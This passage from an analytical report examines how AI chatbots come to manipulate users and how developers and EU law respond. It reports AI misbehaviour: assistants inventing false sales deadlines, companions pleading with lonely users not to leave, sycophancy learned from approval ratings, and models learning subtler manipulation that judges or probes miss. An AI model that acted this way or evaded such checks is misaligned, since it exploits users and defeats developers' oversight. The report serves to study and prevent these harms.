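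The choice of examples also matters. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in examples about manipulation. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't falsely claim that a loved one has died, so a developer learns more by deciding whether a companion chatbot may say it enjoyed the evening.

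### Training against manipulative replies

The most direct method is to collect conversations in which a model might manipulate the user and train it to reply honestly. Because people can't rate enough replies, developers often use a second model to rate them and lower the reward whenever it detects a sign of manipulation.

Whether this works depends on what the judge misses. In the earlier approval example, a manipulative reply to a susceptible user scored 0.9 and an honest one 0.6. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of manipulative replies and a share *f* of honest ones, and each flag costs *k* points. Manipulation stops paying when

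(s − f) × k > 0.3

If the judge flags 90% of manipulative replies and 5% of honest ones, any penalty above about 0.35 is enough to discourage manipulation. If the model learns a subtler tactic that the judge flags only 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2. A penalty between those two values would remove the obvious manipulation and reward the subtle kind. But a very large penalty makes the model avoid anything that resembles manipulation, including honest warnings.

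Williams and colleagues tested two ways to keep a system trained on user feedback from learning to manipulate. They tried mixing in ordinary safety training, and they also tried using another model to filter out harmful replies before the system could learn from them. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the system sometimes learned a subtler form of manipulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues' more accurate models were no less persuasive than the less accurate ones, so a company that wants a persuasive product does not necessarily have to make it dishonest.

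Training can also overshoot. A model trained to avoid flattery may criticize good work, and one trained to avoid urgency may not tell a customer that an offer really does end tonight. Testers can check for this with pairs of conversations that differ in a single fact. For example, the shop's records might say in one conversation that a discount ends tonight, and give no end date in the other. A well-trained assistant mentions the deadline only in the first conversation. A model that has merely learned to avoid mentioning deadlines will leave it out there, while a manipulative model will invent a deadline in the second conversation.

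### Giving user approval less weight

If rewarding approval encourages manipulation, an obvious remedy is to stop rewarding approval. OpenAI in effect did this when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

People are often right about whether an answer helped, so ignoring their ratings altogether would waste useful information. A developer could instead ignore ratings only where they are least trustworthy. Sharma and colleagues found far more risk in conversations about relationships than about software, so it would make sense to keep learning from users' thumbs-up ratings on code and to rely on trained raters for relationship advice.

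Better-informed raters would also help. A rater who can see that a booking tool failed will not reward a model for saying the booking succeeded. Asking users again after a month would reveal some regrets that an immediate rating misses. Neither remedy is complete, because a model can learn to convince raters of wrong answers and can change what users later approve of.

A company that doesn't train on user ratings can still select for manipulation by accident when it chooses which version to release. Suppose it trains ten versions of a companion chatbot without ratings, tests each on a few thousand customers and keeps the one they return to most. If one version happens to plead when people leave, and pleading makes them return more often, the company will tend to choose that version. This selection is much weaker than training on ratings, but it favours the same behaviour, and the company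 repeats it with every release.

### Objectives that give no credit for changing the user

A more ambitious idea is to change the system's objective. A chatbot's reply can raise its score by being useful, or by changing the user into someone who gives higher scores. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect.

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories scored 100 over three rounds, because he came to like what he had first disliked. A path-specific objective instead scores every round by the preferences he would have had without the system's influence. If he would have gone on disliking conspiracy theories, converting him scores −100 − 100 − 100 = −300. Showing him none scores 0, so the system no longer gains by converting him.

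A related method lets the system benefit from changes in the user but penalizes it for causing them. Over *T* rounds, converting Bob gains −100 + 100 × (T − 1), which is 100 after three rounds but 2,800 after thirty. A single penalty of 500 would therefore deter the system from converting Bob over three rounds but not over thirty. To protect him from a companion he might use for years, the developer would have to apply the penalty in every round for as long as the change lasted.

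Both methods require an estimate of how the user would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe. They also treat good and bad changes alike. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the path-specific total would still be −300, so the system would never teach the child to love the piano. And a system that has no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. These objectives have mostly been studied in theory and simulation, and large commercial chatbots are a much harder case than the example with Bob.

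In a cruder version that is practical now, the developer rewards each reply only for its quality at that moment, as judged by raters who don't know whether the user stayed. A system that pleaded with a man not to go to bed would then get no reward for keeping him in the conversation. This removes the incentive to build up dependence over weeks, but not the incentive to flatter a rater within a single reply.

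### Monitoring live conversations

Real users will bring situations that nobody simulated, however carefully a developer trains and tests a model. A company can therefore use a classifier to monitor live conversations and block a suspicious reply, have the model generate another, or record the case for study.

False alarms make automatic blocking difficult. At 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' rate implies 76,000 severe cases. A classifier as accurate as the judge in the earlier worked example would flag about 68,000 of them, along with 5 million harmless conversations. If two more such classifiers checked everything flagged, and all three made their mistakes independently, all three would flag about 55,000 severe cases and 12,500 harmless conversations.

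Repeated checking also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced it because of concerns about hacking, and a check for manipulation could be cheaper. A company that only wants to know how often its product manipulates people can check a random sample of replies, which costs far less than checking every reply before the user sees it.

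Monitoring is weakest where the harm builds up slowly. No single evening in Case B looks alarming, so a monitor would have to follow the man for months and notice that he was sleeping less or had stopped mentioning his friends. A company that may profit from his loneliness would then hold a detailed record of his private life. Many users would reasonably refuse this. A less intrusive approach is to monitor the companion's behaviour instead of the user's, for example by counting how often it objects when people say goodbye.

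### Looking inside the model

As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and what it is about to say. Researchers can record these numbers for manipulative and honest replies, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of reply apart. They can also try to change the model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from these numbers.

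Probes are appealing because they might catch false claims that a reader can't. "The discount ends tonight" reads the same whether it is true or false, but a model that has the product data may represent the sentence differently when it contradicts that data.

Probes seem more promising for deception than for manipulation in general, because deception at least involves a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it writes. An AI companion that says it will be miserable may just be continuing the conversation as a clingy character in a novel would, without anything inside the model that corresponds to a wish to exploit anyone. If manipulation is indifference to revealing reasons, as Klenk holds, a probe would have to detect the absence of concern for revealing them.

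A probe trained on pushy sales talk and neutral product descriptions may also learn to detect sales talk rather than manipulation, and so flag an honest seller. The paired conversations about the discount would also be a good test for this. If a developer rewards a model when the probe detects no manipulation, the model may learn to manipulate in ways the probe misses. It is safer to keep at least one probe out of training and use it only for checking.

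### When someone asks for manipulation

The second kind of resistance, refusing instructions to manipulate, is harder because developers also train models to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then instructions from the developers who build products on its models, then those from users. The company wants models to follow this chain instead of deciding for themselves which instructions to obey, because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

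The protection therefore depends on which rules developers and users can switch off. The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment that its models should never be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Thezvi reports that the October 2026 version leaves the red lines unchanged. Many other rules are defaults that a developer or user can override. This is sensible for matters such as tone, and a user who asks for a one-sided argument has not been manipulated when he gets one. But developers rarely ask for manipulation explicitly. A model can respond to a legitimate instruction, such as "close the sale today", by giving the customer a false deadline.

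Models differ greatly in how well they resist such instructions. Gemini 3 Pro followed Akbulut and colleagues' instruction to use manipulative cues. In simulations by Yue and colleagues, instructions to pursue a particular outcome affected DeepSeek-V3.2 more than GPT-5.4. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused most requests to persuade someone of something plainly harmful, while Gemini 3 Pro refused almost none.

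The last result is encouraging in one respect, because the gap probably reflects what each company chose to train for. The companies had similar resources, and their models had similar ability. But Gemini 3 Pro complied far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model can be worse than the one it replaces. All of these models have successors, so a buyer needs results for the current version.

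Refusing to promote torture is also easier than refusing to pressure a customer, because torture is obviously harmful, while a conversation about buying a washing machine seems ordinary. Testers could measure how readily a model manipulates customers by running the same sales conversation with different system prompts. The first would ask only for helpful advice, the second would add a sales target, the third would add a warning that the target is being missed, and the last would explicitly tell the model to invent a deadline. The most useful result would be the point at which the model begins to manipulate. An assistant that manipulates only when explicitly told to is much safer than one that starts at the first mention of a target, but both might fail a test that used only the explicit instruction.

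Users can also ask for manipulative text, usually to use on somebody else. A person may want a message that will make his sister feel guilty enough to lend him money. A novelist may need the same words for a character, and fraud-prevention staff may need them as a realistic example. Refusing every such request would therefore fail many honest users, but accepting every stated purpose would let people get manipulative messages by lying about why they want them.

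Developers have little control over an open model once they release it. Anyone able to retrain a small Llama model for persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, could also train it to stop refusing requests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into it. The developer also cannot monitor the conversations. Honest businesses that use an open model without modifying it still benefit from its good behaviour, but nobody should describe such a model as resistant to deliberate misuse.

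### How much a clean test proves

"Reliably" could mean that the average rate of manipulation is low, that it is low for every group of users, or that it stays low when an operator pushes for sales. A product can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a system manipulates a susceptible 2% of users in 1% of their conversations and never manipulates anyone else, the average rate is one conversation in 5,000, but the rate for the susceptible users is 50 times higher.

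Even the average is hard to establish. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent conversations and find no manipulation. The true rate need not be zero. If the system manipulates in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

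If testers find no manipulation in n conversations, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of manipulation at about 3/n. For 10,000 conversations, that limit is 0.03%. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, the clean result is compatible with up to 30,000 cases of manipulation daily. To lower that limit to 100 cases a day, testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. One failure in the 10,000 test conversations would raise the limit from 30,000 to about 47,000 cases a day.

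The calculation assumes the testers recognise every case. With a judge that catches only 90% of cases, the limit rises to about 33,000. The judge would also raise false alarms, so a "clean" result usually means people read hundreds of flagged conversations and rejected every flag.

It also assumes that the conversations are independent, and test conversations often aren't. Testers commonly write a few hundred scenarios and generate variations on each. If 10,000 conversations consist of 500 scenarios with 20 variations each, and the model behaves the same way in all variations of a scenario, the test provides only as much evidence as 500 independent conversations. The limit then becomes 0.6%, or 600,000 cases a day.

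The assumption most likely to fail is that test conversations resemble real ones. The rule of three applies only to the kinds of conversation the testers sampled. If 2% of real users are susceptible but none of the simulated users are, the test gives no information about how the system treats susceptible users. It could manipulate them in all 2 million of their daily conversations without contradicting the result. Williams and colleagues' system behaved in roughly this way. Short test conversations and recognisable test prompts weaken the bound further.

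Besides sampling real conversations, testers can examine high-risk groups separately and in larger numbers. If 10,000 conversations with lonely users reveal no manipulation, that puts an upper limit on the likely rate for lonely users, provided the sample or simulation represents them well. Testers also have to repeat the tests after each significant change to the model or the system prompt, since the result applies only to the version tested. If the developer has trained on the old conversations, testers have to use new ones.

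### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts so systematically and substantially that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind would apply safeguards such as further training, monitoring and user verification, and explain in a "safety case" why the remaining risk was acceptable.

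The current version of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and gives no test score that would trigger it. The level concerns misuse of highly capable models, so it would not cover a companion chatbot that pleads with users without being told to. The company may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, on the grounds that its own release would then add little risk. That is logical for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

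OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. An early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for dealing with such risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued that April, removed it. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. By "severe" it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

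OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails. It probably fails the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, since opinions change gradually and much of the change fades. Google DeepMind also expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks that society could defend itself, but it concludes only that the risk does not justify very costly security for the model. That conclusion seems better, because slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody is measuring it. OpenAI could at least have made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. Thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it had not. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, was less critical and told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue.

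OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model came close to its critical threshold for cybersecurity. The following month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version. Because hacking prompted the rewrite, there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to it. However, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess.

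Anthropic's clearest commitment is its constitution, which covers how Claude behaves rather than how capable it is. The table compares how these commitments apply to the two invented cases.

| Commitment | Case A: the false deadline | Case B: the pleading companion |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Outside it: the harm is too small | Outside it: nobody misused the model |
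| OpenAI's tracked risk categories | Outside them | Outside them |
| OpenAI's red line on manipulation | Covered | Covered if the plea counts as manipulation |
| Anthropic's constitution | Covered: false urgency | Covered if the plea exploits his emotions |

The rules of behaviour are much more relevant to ordinary users than the risk frameworks. They are also harder to enforce, because a model can break them in any conversation without anyone noticing, while a framework at least requires a decision before release.

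### The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists can point to the large differences between existing models in how they handle harmful persuasion requests, and between companion apps in how they respond to goodbyes, which suggest that much of today's manipulation is avoidable with known methods. Avoiding it may not make systems much less persuasive, since factual argument persuades people well and added manipulative cues had no detectable effect on the policy outcomes in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. They can add that nobody demands perfection of human sales staff. Unlike a sales manager, a company can inspect millions of its chatbot's conversations and correct a fault in every copy at once.

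Sceptics answer that developers have mostly shown they can remove the kinds of manipulation they measure. As long as companies earn more when people stay, buy or approve, training and product decisions will keep favouring whatever influence the tests miss. This worry is well founded because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It applies most strongly to AI companions, because the attachment they sell can also harm the user, and least to coding tools.

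Another objection is that technical methods can't settle what manipulation is. Someone has to label examples before a developer can train a model, a judge or a probe, and the labels reflect that person's view of what counts as manipulation. A developer who thinks manipulation must be hidden will train a companion chatbot that pleads openly with its users. One who objects to any emotional pressure may train a chatbot that won't tell a smoker how frightened his children are. Both developers could truthfully report a manipulation rate of zero under their own definitions.

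This objection holds for borderline cases, on which Akbulut and colleagues' raters and judge agreed little more than half the time. It is weaker for the false deadline, the invented bereavement or the booking that never happened, which are manipulative on nearly every account. Developers can work on those before philosophers agree on a definition. For the rest, they could publish their own definition with labelled examples, so that outsiders can dispute the choices and apply other definitions to the same conversations. A claim such as "we found no false urgency in 10,000 sampled conversations with this version of our shopping assistant" is much narrower than "our system does not manipulate", but outsiders can check it.

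## What does EU law already prohibit?

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only where it leads someone to a decision that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so a shop whose chatbot invents a deadline probably breaks consumer law but not the AI Act. It is less certain whether a companion chatbot that begs its users to stay breaks the AI Act, because that depends on how much harm it does.

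The Act's two bans on manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), issued the same month, give the most detailed account of what the bans mean. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The conditions for a violation

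The general ban is in Article 5(1)(a). It applies to both providers and deployers, and all of these conditions must hold:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
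- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a separate condition.

The ban applies to open-source systems, although the Act exempts them from many other duties. People who use a system for purely personal purposes are exempt. A man who has a chatbot write a message to make his sister feel guilty does not violate the Act unless what he is doing is a crime, but the chatbot's provider still has to comply.

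### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. Most of the European Commission's examples are images shown too briefly to notice or sounds too quiet to hear. A text chatbot cannot use these. Manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more for chatbots. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation in a way that undermines free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

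Recital 29, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, says the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. An AI companion's open plea can therefore count as a manipulative technique. In this respect the law differs from Susser and colleagues, who argue that manipulation is hidden influence.

The Commission also thinks the ban covers systems that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it. It names two causes known from research, manipulative training data and training on people's ratings, and cites Carroll and colleagues' paper.

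This interpretation is sensible, but the word "purposefully" makes it open to challenge, because a company could say that nobody there wanted the companion to plead. The Commission's answer is that the system itself can deploy the technique, since the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Commission can also point out that the ban covers distortion that is only an "effect". But "effect" refers to the person's behaviour and "purposefully" to the technique, so a company could still argue that the technique needs a human purpose, and could quote the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly. The problem is smaller for deception, because the Commission treats "deceptive techniques" as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply. It is therefore easier to apply the ban to a false deadline that a model learned to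 invent than to a plea it learned to make.

Even on the Commission's reading, the ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A chatbot that makes factual mistakes is also probably not using a deceptive technique if the provider has warned users about its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

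In practice, this makes the ban something like a duty of care. A developer that tested its AI companion for pleading and fixed any it found would be in a much stronger position than one that never tested. Ignorance shouldn't protect a developer, because the Commission considers what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen rather than what it did foresee.

The European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse by others. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards.

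All this would have more legal force if it were in the Act itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. It also set binding rules on when a lack of safeguards makes such a system illegal to sell. It set no such rules for manipulation and left the wording of both manipulation bans unchanged.

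### Distorting a decision

According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires some understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the choice. The prohibition applies only if the technique substantially reduces a person's ability to make such a decision.

Regulators need not show that anyone's behaviour changed. The Commission borrows this rule from consumer law, where a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision. Under the AI Act, regulators usually consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but they may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception is important for chatbots because some users may be more susceptible than others. Williams and colleagues' system gave harmful advice only to the susceptible 2% of its simulated users,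 so a test based on the average user would have missed it.

The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. It describes a persuasive system as one that explains its objectives and how it works, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate that information. Few adverts do all this, and most sales assistants, human or AI, wouldn't either. A lot of everyday influence therefore doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion but is still legal under the AI Act, mainly because it does too little harm to meet the conditions of the ban.

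### How much harm is significant

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count, but inciting someone to self-harm is clearly serious enough.

The number of people affected probably cannot make up for small individual losses. Suppose a false deadline leads 100,000 customers to pay €30 more each than they would have paid elsewhere. Most people would call the total of €3 million significant, but the Commission also says that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case, and for most customers €30 is neither. This is a serious limitation, because a chatbot that deals with millions of people can be expected to cause many small losses.

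Psychological harm can build up slowly and be severe before anybody notices. The Commission accepts this and says that the timing of harm such as addiction-like behaviour doesn't matter, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. But it excludes harm from causes outside the system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life that make him depressed. A company whose AI companion attracts lonely people will argue that they were lonely already. This argument seems weaker if the company designed the product for lonely people, since it could easily have foreseen who would use it.

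### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A violation requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, although the European Commission says that a harm too small to count for most adults may be significant for a child. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may already be less able to make one.

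The Commission's examples of prohibited exploitation include an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance, and one that advertises predatory loans in poor neighbourhoods. Temporary hardship, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can also count as a specific economic situation. The kind of phone someone owns does not, even though it gives some indication of their income. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. However, its provider may be in violation if it knows about the problem and the likely serious harm and does nothing.

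The list does not include loneliness. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness isn't specific to a social or economic situation, though exploiting it may still violate the general ban. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it means that the people most attracted to AI companions get no special protection unless they are also young, old, disabled or in hardship.

### The Commission's examples

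The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, though it stresses that each real case needs its own assessment.

| Product | Likely to be prohibited | Likely to be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Uses emotional cues that make people dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour | Uses a human-like design to be more engaging, without being likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency |
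| Advertising | Exploits emotional dependency or hidden cues to push people into very harmful financial decisions | Personalises adverts to people's preferences without manipulative techniques |
| Health chatbot | Leads users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water | Uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking |

The Commission considers the smoking chatbot legal because it benefits users, even though it uses subliminal influence, the clearest kind of manipulation in the AI Act. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the chatbot causes process harm but no outcome harm. The Act bans manipulation only when there is outcome harm or a serious risk of it, so Article 5 does not support the view that manipulating people for their own good is wrong.

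The two companions also differ mainly in their effects, since both are human-like and both try to keep users engaged. To tell whether its product is prohibited, a developer therefore has to find out whether users are becoming dependent, as well as check the product's design.

Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, since recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices. The Commission's example of manipulative advertising is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Whether that would be illegal under Article 5 again depends on the harm.

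### Cases A and B under the ban

In Case A, the invented deadline is a deceptive technique. It probably impaired the customer's decision by giving her a false reason not to compare prices, and she might well have held off buying that evening without it. But she now owns a working washing machine that she was already thinking of buying, and if she paid €80 too much, that is almost certainly not significant harm. The harm could be significant if she was heavily in debt and the assistant talked her into a loan she couldn't repay. Article 5(1)(b) might then apply too, if the system exploited her debts.

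Case B is harder. The companion's plea could be a manipulative technique even though the man can see it, provided he could not resist it. The company will say he could resist it, because he can close the app at any time. His history may show otherwise, for example if he has often tried to leave and failed. The condition about decisions seems to be satisfied, because he stays for an hour he would otherwise have spent asleep.

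The outcome then depends on whether the pleading caused significant harm. If a year of it leaves him dependent on the companion, cut off from his friends and short of sleep most nights, the harm could well be significant. The European Commission recognises emotional dependence and insomnia as possible effects. A regulator would still have to link that harm to the pleading, rather than to his earlier loneliness or the hours of conversation he enjoyed.

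### What consumer law adds

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling, with or without AI. It bans certain practices in all circumstances, including falsely claiming, to get an immediate decision, that a product or particular terms for it will be available only for a very limited time. This describes Case A almost exactly. An authority would not have to show that the customer suffered significant harm or that an average consumer would have believed the claim.

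The retailer would gain little by arguing that it never told the model to invent a deadline, so nobody made the claim "in order to" do anything. The directive also bans false information about prices that is likely to mislead an average consumer, whatever the trader intended. In 2015, in a case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the Court of Justice decided that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A single false statement by a chatbot could therefore count as one.

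Consumer law is less clear about Case B. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, and it is unclear whether an AI companion's hold over someone attached to it would count as such a position. Under the directive, however, courts must consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and severe loneliness might qualify.

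The directive also requires a transaction. There is clearly one if the companion pleads when the man tries to cancel his subscription. The argument is harder if it only tries to keep him chatting, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive defines transactions broadly enough to include continuing to use a service. Consumer law may therefore cover companions that the AI Act does not, although a regulator would be relying on general clauses written long before anyone sold AI companions.

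The directive applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it normally does not cover a political campaign whose chatbot misleads voters. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires labels on political adverts and restricts the use of personal data to target them online, but it does not ban manipulative arguments in general.

### Platform and data protection law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It looks well suited to chatbots that plead with users, because it has no significant-harm threshold. But the Act defines an "online platform" as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not public.

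The ban probably covers a shopping assistant on a marketplace or a chatbot inside a social network, because it is part of the platform's interface. It probably doesn't cover a standalone companion app. Apps such as Character.ai, where users publish characters for others to talk to, fall in between. The public catalogue of characters looks like a platform, but it is unclear whether the ban covers what a character writes in a private chat. The European Commission mentions chatbots among the products that may come from companies outside the Digital Services Act's categories.

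Article 25 also does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. In Case A, consumer law would therefore govern the false deadline even if the retail site is an online platform.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to process personal data fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European data protection authorities consider that dark patterns violate this requirement when they manipulate people into weakening the protection of their data. Arguably, a companion also processes data unfairly if it uses what the man has confided about his loneliness to make its pleas more effective. But the GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and a companion needs hardly any to make the same plea to everyone.

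### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines to help companies comply, and there is also a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

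These rules prevent AI systems from posing as human beings, but do little about other kinds of manipulation. The man in Case B knows that his companion is a program, and an AI label on the false deadline would not have made the customer in Case A safer. The European Commission considers disclosure a way to reduce the risk, but accepts that labelled chatbots and deepfakes could still violate the ban on manipulation in some cases.

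### The largest models

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic", or large-scale, risks. These are broadly the models trained with the most computing power. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes a way to do so.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the Code must always consider. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must test for the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

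Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign is still bound by the underlying legal duty and must find another way to show that it complies. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

Unlike Article 5, the Code requires a company to look for a dangerous ability before anyone has used it on a victim. But for ordinary users, it has a similar weakness to Google DeepMind's framework. One false deadline is far too small to be a systemic risk. A tendency to flatter hundreds of millions of people might qualify, but a provider could argue that it is not "strategic".

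### Dates and fines

The 2026 Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the bans on manipulation, which were already in force. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the transparency duties were not postponed in substance either. They began on 2 August 2026 as planned, though older systems have four more months to start marking generated content. Massa, Grech and Scicluna add that the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on the same day.

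| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act, disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | 17 February 2024 | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
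| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |

For large companies, the maximum fine for violating the AI Act's ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% exceeds €35 million once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €1.4 million.

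The Omnibus gave companies slightly above that size a similar concession for the AI Act's lesser fines, but not for violations of Article 5. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore still be fined the full €35 million, which is 35% of its turnover. But authorities must keep fines proportionate, which would probably prevent a fine that large.

Which authority can impose the fine depends on who built the product. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this as an expansion of the Office's powers. National authorities supervise most other products. The AI Office would normally supervise a companion that runs on its maker's own model, while a national authority would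 supervise one that runs on another company's model.

### Is the ban too vague and too narrow?

Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann criticised the wording in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating it. They argued that the key terms were ambiguous and that the draft did not specify which manipulative techniques an AI system might use. They therefore described three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from psychology and behavioural economics, and proposed changes to make both bans more protective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also from 2023, proposed that the law cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour.

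Part of this criticism is out of date. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, along with financial harm and social and economic vulnerability. The law now also covers unintended effects. The guidelines define terms that the Act does not, and they count forming opinions as part of decision-making.

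But the final Act still does not define a manipulative technique or significant harm, and the guidelines that define them are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. Companies have to judge correctly when an influence becomes "appreciable", a distortion "material" and a harm "significant", and reasonable people could disagree about each.

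The harm threshold is the more serious problem. Critics who think manipulation is wrong in itself will say that the Act lets companies manipulate people as long as each victim loses little. The threshold also makes prevention harder, because an authority may have to wait for evidence of serious harm before acting against a tactic that everyone agrees is manipulative.

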